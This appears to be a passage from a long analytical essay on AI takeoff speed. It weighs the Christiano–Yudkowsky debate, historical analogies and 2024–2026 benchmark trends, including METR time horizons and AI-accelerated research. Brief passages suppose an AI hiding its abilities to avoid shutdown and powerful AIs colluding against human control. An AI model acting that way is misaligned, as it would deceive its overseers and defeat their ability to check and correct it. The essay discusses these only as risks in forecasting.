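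He also noted that a year before Bitcoin, no digital currency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that no chimpanzee has flown a spaceship a tenth of the way to the Moon. He thought people can find a forerunner for anything in hindsight, so the existence of forerunners doesn't help predict how sudden the effects will be.

Yudkowsky also doubted that large investments would make progress smooth. People spent heavily on vehicles in 1903 and on weapons in 1942, but hardly any of that money went to the Flyer or the first pile. Similarly, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while almost nobody worked on the method that turned out to matter.

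He rejected world output as a measure because regulation and habit keep new technology out of much of the economy. A vaccine that takes a day to design still takes years to approve. An AI that expected people to shut it down might also hide its abilities. Output could therefore stay on its old trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano answered that factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and computer chips had more room to grow, and that it was unlikely that every country would hold them back.

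Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to rely on world output as a warning sign. But it isn't evidence that AI itself improves in jumps, because red tape could hide smooth progress as easily as jumps.

### What the pile is evidence for

Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a multiplication factor, k, of 0.999 leads to completely different behaviour from one of 1.001. In his analogy, each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads on average to k more, so the improvements die out if k is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1.

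The arithmetic supports him up to a point. After 10,000 generations, a k of 1.001 multiplies the starting number by about 22,000, while a k of 0.999 divides it by about the same amount. But k gives the growth per generation, not per day. The doubling time also depends on how long a generation lasts:

| k | Generations to double | If each lasts a thousandth of a second | If each lasts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
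| 1.001 | 693 | 0.7 seconds | 58 years |
| 1.01 | 70 | 0.07 seconds | 6 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 0.007 seconds | 7 months |

If a round of AI research took a month, an AI that had barely passed the threshold would take decades to double its abilities. Growth would become fast only if k kept rising or the rounds got shorter.

Christiano said that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but did not accept that the slower AI would come more than two years earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the discussion, suggested describing their disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to take off unaided. That time is infinite for today's AI but becomes finite at some point. Christiano thought the first finite time would be long, while Yudkowsky thought it would be short.

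The Chicago pile is a better example for Christiano on this point, because its power doubled only about once a minute even after it passed the threshold. But unlike a pile, an AI that got better at AI research could redesign itself and raise its own multiplication factor, k, and then the slow stage might be short.

As Yudkowsky said, the earlier piles produced no useful power, but Fermi's team measured the neutron multiplication factor, k, in them and predicted almost exactly how large a pile would go critical. So a forerunner with no practical effect can still give warning if somebody measures the right quantity. Christiano suggested measuring how well AI systems can advance AI without human help. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be.

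Passing the threshold had little immediate effect either, since the first pile produced about half a watt. The bomb is a stronger example of a sudden effect. Christiano called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI, and noted that developing it took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb too, since some graph of destruction per dollar would surely make it look ordinary. AI Impacts' cost estimates come close to such a graph, and they show that the early bombs delivered energy no more cheaply than TNT.

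### What the aeroplane is evidence for

Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation grew into an industry as it improved. He thought the low value of early aircraft also explained why so few people had worked on flight. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, summarized the disagreement by saying that Yudkowsky thought the Wrights knew a valuable secret, while Christiano thought everybody knew roughly where to look and knew that success would not make them rich.

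The record supports Christiano's view that flight had little economic effect at first, since aeroplanes earned little money for years after 1903. He is less convincing about why the field was small. The Wrights stopped flying for more than two years to protect an invention they expected to sell. Other people stayed away because, like Simon Newcomb, they thought powered flight was impossible or far off. A field can therefore be empty because experts have misjudged what is possible, even if the potential reward is large.

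Aircraft range is a useful test of Yudkowsky's claim about forerunners. Alcock and Brown flew about 1,880 miles to cross the Atlantic in 1919. An aeroplane with 95% of that range would have come down in the sea 94 miles short, so it would have been useless for that crossing. But a little over twenty miles was enough to cross the English Channel in 1909, and other journeys needed a hundred miles or five hundred, so each gain in range made more trips possible.

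Suppose there are 100 equally valuable routes, 20, 40 and so on up to 2,000 miles long. Each extra 20 miles of range then adds 1% to the total value, and progress looks smooth although every route has a sharp threshold. Now suppose that the 1,880-mile route is worth as much as all the others together. An aeroplane that can fly 1,860 miles captures 47% of the total value, and another 20 miles of range raises this to 97%.

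Christiano expected AI to develop as aviation did, with systems becoming good enough for different jobs at different times. Yudkowsky thought that one ability, reasoning general enough to improve itself, would matter more than the rest. The history of aviation can't settle this disagreement, because aeroplanes don't improve their own design.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thought the most important comparison was with evolution. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Yudkowsky inferred that a fairly small change to the design of a mind can greatly expand what it can do, and that AI researchers might come across such a change.

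The roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor are about 1.4% of the 500 million or so years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI, counting from 1955, is about one year. Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced, and there is no reason the two histories should run at proportional speeds.

Christiano considered the chimpanzee comparison the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology. An ability that nothing selects for can stay undeveloped for a long time, then improve quickly when circumstances change. But AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should make any easy improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. The company's sales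 would leap when somebody noticed, but few companies make that mistake.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution was not selecting humans for physics either. It favoured people who could chip flint and outwit each other, and the resulting brains could also design a nuclear reactor. On this view, the skills that make up general ability arrive together, so developers can't necessarily get 10% of the benefit partway through development.

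Some of the disagreement was about brain size. Christiano thought that humans probably differed from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons, which would suggest that AI improves steadily as developers make it larger. Yudkowsky asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, had not become intelligent first. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons.

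Animals may also differ in how much they gain from intelligence. In the discussion transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual jobs. He expects it to be lower still for animals without hands. If he is right, whales and elephants would have gained little from greater intelligence, even if it could have evolved easily.

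Jaan Tallinn, who also took part in the discussions, summarised another explanation: human brains may only have crossed a threshold that let culture accumulate, and the accumulated culture eventually made the spaceships possible. An AI that learns from human writing starts with much of that culture, so it may have no similar threshold left to cross.

The comparison shows that a large, fairly rapid gain in general ability is possible. But it is a single case, and the gain came from a process that was not aiming for it, so we can infer little from it about how likely such a gain is in AI.

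### Physics or a list of past inventions

Bensinger objected to predicting the effects of AI from a list of other inventions. He compared the use of general base rates to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. In his example, an alien tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day make it possible to build bombs that can level cities, and that person wants to know whether such a bomb could destroy the whole Earth. The sizes of past ships and buildings are almost no help, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. For AI, he would start from what human-level scientific reasoning can do.

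Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it reasonable to start with how often past technologies had sudden, large effects. If nuclear weapons were the only one of twenty technologies to have such an effect, someone who knew nothing else about a new technology should give it a 5% chance of doing the same. Learning that it used entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise the estimate, but Shah could find nothing in AI that corresponds to new physics. He expected human-level AI to be ordinary AI on a larger scale, and saw no more reason to expect a sudden jump at that level than at the first bridge longer than ten metres.

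Bayes' rule shows how much a detail of this kind could matter. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If new physics were ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, the odds would become 10 to 19, or 34%. If it were only twice as common, the chance would rise to about 10%. Shah and Bensinger could therefore agree about the method and still disagree about AI. Bensinger thought that human intelligence was itself the relevant detail, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once.

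The earlier inventions support Bensinger's view of what determines the size of a jump. The properties of the yttrium compound determined how far the superconductivity record rose in 1987, regardless of what had happened in other technologies. But physicists had not been able to predict those properties, whereas Fermi had a theory of the pile good enough to calculate from. Nobody in 2021 had a theory of intelligence that reliable, so a base rate was still a sensible place to start.

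Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, named three things that past inventions could teach:

- Different fields may have underlying similarities, though he found it fairly convincing that physics says little about intelligence.
- Great leaps of insight are rare, so if one route to AGI needs a great leap and another doesn't, people are more likely to take the second.
- People tend to overestimate how much a new technology differs from the old ones, and forecasters of AI may be doing the same.

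Bensinger answered that nobody in 1800 could have worked out how powerful a nuclear bomb would be from the rarity of insight or from human bias. That is true, but Ngo's second point is still useful for predicting who will develop a technology and how. If no great leap is needed, several groups are likely to be at a similar stage, like the laboratories that raced to count the neutrons from fission.

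### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Astral Codex Ten uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side answers the other's comparison with a different one. One side says that takeoff will be slow because AI resembles the computer, and the other says that it will be fast because AI resembles the atomic bomb. A parody of this kind of argument claims that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle.

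Christiano and Yudkowsky both cited the aeroplane in support of their opposing views. Christiano listed aeroplanes among the ordinary technologies that AI would resemble, along with cars, trains, rockets and computers. Yudkowsky said that he could as easily point to the Wright Flyer as to the atomic bomb. Christiano was thinking of decades of growth in an industry, and Yudkowsky of the moment when a machine first worked. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the aeroplane is an example of gradual or sudden progress depends on the metric.

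It is just as hard to decide how crowded a field is. One critic of Christiano's argument pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wrights began, but that the field of flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After any surprise, a gradualist could define the field narrowly enough to say that it had been empty. The theory is useful for forecasting only if its supporters define the field beforehand.

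Yudkowsky extended the argument to people. He had heard that Apple's co-founder, Steve Jobs, could not find a successor 90% as good as himself, even with billions of people in the world and Apple able to pay almost anything. He thought a gradualist should have expected Jobs to have near-equals. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation. The example is also weak because differences between people don't show how a technology improves.

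Christiano's rule was to expect progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field. Most years are uneventful for batteries, solar panels and microscopes, and he argued that anyone who expected frequent jumps would be wrong almost every year. He also complained that Yudkowsky kept describing gradualists as surprised by events without making his own predictions in advance. Yudkowsky said that his more confident predictions concerned a late stage of AI, when a bet would come too late to be much use. This may be true, but his successful examples count for less because he chose them after the fact.

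### Arrival and aftermath

"Fast takeoff" can mean a jump to human-level AI or very fast growth afterwards. The researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes these two claims, and either could be true without the other. AI might reach human level in small steps and then improve very quickly, or reach it in one leap and then improve slowly, as aircraft did for years after the first powered flight.

Christiano expected a gradual arrival and a fast aftermath. In one scenario he described, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over its own development. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

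6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Taken literally, this means an unlimited number of doublings within a year. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before then, but the first five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take less than a year. In the model described in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, significantly superhuman AI similarly arrives within a year of AI that can do every human job.

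The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky was therefore mainly about the years before takeoff. Christiano expected people to see AI transforming the economy and have time to prepare, while Yudkowsky thought life might look fairly normal until very near the end. The histories of the aeroplane and the nuclear pile are relevant to those years, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after takeoff, because neither machine began improving itself.

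### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI described as an attempt to warn as many people as possible about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he expected everyone to die even if AI first doubled the world economy over four years. To answer him, a gradualist therefore has to show both that AI improves gradually and that people would use the extra time to make it safe.

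In a discussion with Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assumes that if he is wrong about the risks, there will be a clear sign before it is too late. Cotra doubts that people could simply build up defences by using some AIs to check others, since powerful AIs might work together against human control. Her worry would apply even if each system were only slightly better than the last.

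The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend more on views of history than on technical facts. They describe three possible worlds: singularity, where new ideas outpace the obstacles to further progress; steady state, where they keep pace; and stagnation, where they fall behind. They think nobody can prove in advance which one we are in.

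A confident choice of curve can be wrong. Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless exponential growth, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%. Modis was right that a percentage must stop rising somewhere, but the early data were not enough to predict the level.

Fisher and Severini want historians and philosophers to join the debate, and they partly blame universities for neglecting such long-term questions. This is good advice for using analogies, since a historian of aviation would quickly ask which flight and which metric people meant. But they go too far in treating the trajectory of technology as beyond scientific proof. The future of nuclear energy was uncertain in 1941, and measurements resolved much of that uncertainty within two years.

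In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also call for historians of technology to take part in forecasting. They want monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extending trends. They think the most relevant warning sign is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is the closest AI equivalent of Fermi's k. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but Sarma and colleagues warn that competition may make them reluctant to share the results.

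## Jumps, trends and duplicate results in AI itself

A famous break with the past in AI came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in which programs labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large database of pictures that people had sorted by subject. A program could offer five labels for each picture and made an error if none was right. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, got 16.4% of the pictures wrong, or 15.3% with extra training data. The best rival got 26.2% wrong.

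| Year | Winner's error rate, without extra data |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet. At that rate it would have reached 23.4% in 2012:

(23.4 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 = about 3 years

If the error rate had been falling by a steady percentage each year, AlexNet's jump was equal to about four years of progress. AI Impacts also found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the past trend. These figures are rough because that trend consists of only two contests. AlexNet changed the direction of a whole field, but its jump was small compared with those in superconductors or explosives.

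The change in the rate of progress was larger. Before AlexNet, the error rate was on course to halve in about eight years. Afterwards it halved about every 16 months. In most of the trends where AI Impacts found a jump, progress also sped up afterwards.

AlexNet also built on years of earlier work. Yann LeCun trained networks of this type to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Switzerland ran similar networks on graphics chips, as the Toronto group later did, and won a traffic-sign recognition contest. If the Toronto group had not entered in 2012, someone else would probably have won with the same method within a year or two.

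### The speed-up of 2024

The next jump that many people noticed came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding a model when its final answer is correct. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trends of four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score; time horizons; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

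An index of this kind has to compare models that took different tests. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used a formula from the theory of human exams:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance, and if two units higher, an 88% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results.

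Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, like the one that fitted the Royal Navy's ships. A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always match old data better, so a close match is weak evidence that the curve is right. Epoch AI therefore tested how well each curve predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curves to the early models' scores, compared their predictions with the scores of the next six months, added one more model, and repeated the process until the data ran out.

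Epoch AI judged the curves by their root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Suppose one curve misses three later scores by 1, 1 and 4 points and another misses each by 2. The average miss is 2 points for both, but the root-mean-square errors are about 2.4 and 2, so the second curve ranks higher. Epoch AI also left out observations in turn to see whether the best curve changed, and counted a curve among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these checks.

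For the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual metrics nearly as well, so the data can't rule out an acceleration without a sudden break.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. The three metrics on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

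Pretraining loss gives a very different date for the speed-up. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model is trained to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The move to reasoning models therefore raised the capability score substantially while barely changing the loss.

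OpenAI's loss then began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small. But every model was tested on the same sample, so newer and harder tests can't explain the change.

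### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its leading models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

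Mythos Preview alarmed many people, mainly because it was so good at finding ways to break into software, but its lead is tiny on the scale AI Impacts used. A ten-year lead would have put it 136 points above the line. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores only 150 on Epoch AI's version of the index.

Estimates of the change in slope depended heavily on its assumed starting point. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The higher estimate comes from two models released two months apart, so it mostly measures the jump itself.

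One explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus models. A company that introduces a larger size gets a gain it can't repeat every two months. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research without giving details. It may also have tuned its models to its own tests, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only one point above the old trend. This fits the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump by a bigger model. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview still held the record, above the trend. The Opus 4.7 result also doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview helped researchers, because nine days was far too short for that help to appear in a finished product.

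The slope seems to have changed as well. In November a pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the models after it still improved about 1.6 times as fast as those before. A jump plus this smaller change of slope matched the scores quite well, so much of the apparent doubling of Anthropic's pace could come from the jump alone. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell how much.

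Release dates also affect how large a jump looks to the public. If a company finishes four models in a year and releases only the last, outsiders see one large advance where employees saw four small ones.

### Time horizons and progress inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon using tasks that people have also attempted. It fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

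*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a doubling time of about four months, down from seven.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |

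The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

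Multiplying a time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain why progress seems to have slowed in Anthropic's examples. Its models' time horizon rose 22-fold in a year, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half, and then eightfold the next year, to 12 hours. The first year's gain included the easier range below 30 minutes.

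METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. He finds that, for the same models, the forecast time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data shows and 41 times as long as Google's shows. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

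This is a strong reason not to take a 12-hour time horizon to mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. It is weaker evidence that progress has been slow, because it covers only a few months and people may give better models harder work. METR's newer tasks also show a gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

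METR also spent eleven weeks examining progress inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

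Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

Other evidence suggests that computing power is not the main cause. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. The Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, less than people often assume.

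Better algorithms leave more room for sudden gains in AI than added computing power does. Computing power grows about as fast as factories can make chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. A better algorithm can take effect on existing machines as soon as someone thinks of it, although many small improvements from many researchers would still add up to fairly smooth progress.

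### A leap on a single test

Scores on individual tests often rise far more suddenly than the indexes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

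A leap like this doesn't require a leap in the underlying skill. Suppose a game takes 50 moves and one mistake loses it:

Chance of winning = (chance of getting each move right)⁵⁰

| Chance of getting each move right | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A model whose accuracy on single moves improves from 90% to 99.5% goes from almost never winning to usually winning. If its accuracy rose by one percentage point a month, its score would stay under 10% for five months and then rise steeply. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't follow this rule exactly, but any test that needs many correct steps in a row will behave similarly.

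An index smooths out these leaps because it combines tests of different difficulty. If each of forty tests leaps in a different month, the average climbs steadily. A particular ability, including a dangerous one, can therefore change suddenly while the index rises at a steady rate.

Test design adds to the effect. A test that every model passes is not very informative, so designers choose problems that current models fail. Scores on a new test therefore tend to start near zero, where they can only stay or rise. A new test also has no earlier trend, so nobody can convert the jump on ARC-AGI-3 into years of past progress. The jump still reflects a real change in what the models can do, since in eight months they went from failing nearly all these games to solving most of them.

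### Whether AI capability has a scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the question of whether AI progress is smooth has no definite answer, because AI capability lacks an interval scale. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. A score of 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test may show that someone is better than a person who scored 4, but not that they are 50% better.

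He points out that time horizons give absurd results if each extra minute counts equally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute step between them would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at the recent rate.

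The ECI avoids this problem only by assuming a formula that fixes how many points separate a model that gets 50% on a test from one that gets 88%. A different formula could fit the results about as well and give different gaps between models.

Lewis offers another explanation for the speed-up of 2024. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and step-by-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. On average, these tests separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. If the formula does not fully allow for this, steady progress would look faster once the new tests arrived. METR's tasks could have the same flaw, since METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and the trend bends near the join. WeirdML, a single test with no join, showed no bend.

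This is a serious objection to treating the three metrics as independent evidence. The speed-up may still have been real, because the same pattern would appear if RL had really improved mathematics and programming but done little for WeirdML. Lewis calls the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive.

Even without a general scale of capability, not every jump is a matter of taste. Rescaling the vertical axis can make the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview look large or small next to earlier gaps, but it can't put another released model between them or change the month in which a model first does a particular job. People who need warning of a specific danger can measure the relevant ability directly.

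### How quickly rivals matched the first reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and showed that it improved both with more RL and with more time to think. It did not explain its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Other laboratories followed within months:

| Model | Developer | Date | Weeks after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek, China | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
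| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba, China | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot, China | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 are an example of multiple discovery. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods on the same day, and both had found that they could mostly reward correct final answers and let the model work out how to reason. Researchers had expected to need a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, or a search through many possible lines of thought. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% and Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%, close to the 79.2% that DeepSeek reported for o1. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, counts DeepSeek-R1 as the first open model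 to surpass o1.

Neither company could have copied the other's finished paper, but they were not working independently of OpenAI, because they knew from o1 that the approach worked. Physicists were in a similar position in February 1987, when they knew that superconductivity above 90 K was possible but did not yet know the ingredients. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied deliberately copying the models' reasoning but acknowledged that its training data included web pages containing text from them.

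If OpenAI had not released o1, another lab would probably have produced a reasoning model, plausibly six months to a year later, because the ingredients were widely known. DeepSeek had published its version of RL in February 2024, seven months before o1. The delay would have postponed the speed-up but not necessarily made it smaller, since the gain came from the method.

AI systems have also produced duplicate proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within three days of each other that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and both had solved the same five. This is weak evidence about research, because the organisers already had solutions and strong students solve such problems every year.

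Publication may hide duplicate AI proofs of open problems, as Merton thought it hid duplicate human discoveries. But a laboratory could test whether another model could also have solved the problem. It could take another company's model that finished training before the proof appeared, give it the same problem without internet access, run it a thousand times and count the failures. Historians can almost never count the failures of human discoverers in this way.

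### When AI does part of the research

People made all the earlier inventions in this history. The number of engineers and the speed at which they worked changed slowly, so a year was a fairly stable unit for measuring progress. AI systems now do part of the work in AI research.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its systems. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It argues that these gains matter because ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If past inventions came mostly from gradual accumulation, automating this incremental work could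 speed up progress even if AI never has a great idea.

A fourfold gain in output doesn't make progress four times as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If two-thirds of the work becomes four times as fast, the work as a whole becomes twice as fast, which happens to match METR's estimate for Anthropic. Even if that two-thirds took no time at all, the whole would be only three times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over more of the remaining third, such as choosing which experiments to run.

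Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on how quickly that share grows. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assumption of compounding is the weak point, because one doubling of speed can't show whether the next will take more or less time.

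Historical rates need adjusting even if the acceleration stops here. The average trend AI Impacts studied had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. If such jumps depend on the amount of research rather than on elapsed time, doubling the speed of research would raise the chance to 0.2% a year, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 1%. Even if progress stayed smooth, a step that once took a year would take six months or five weeks at those speeds, while the people who test models and write laws might work no faster.

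Automated research could also change how often the same discovery is made more than once. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they may find the same ideas and miss the same ones. Rival companies' models have read much of the same text, which should make duplicate discoveries more common between companies too. If companies keep their results secret to avoid helping rivals, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, there will be less to prevent duplication, and outsiders will find it harder to detect.
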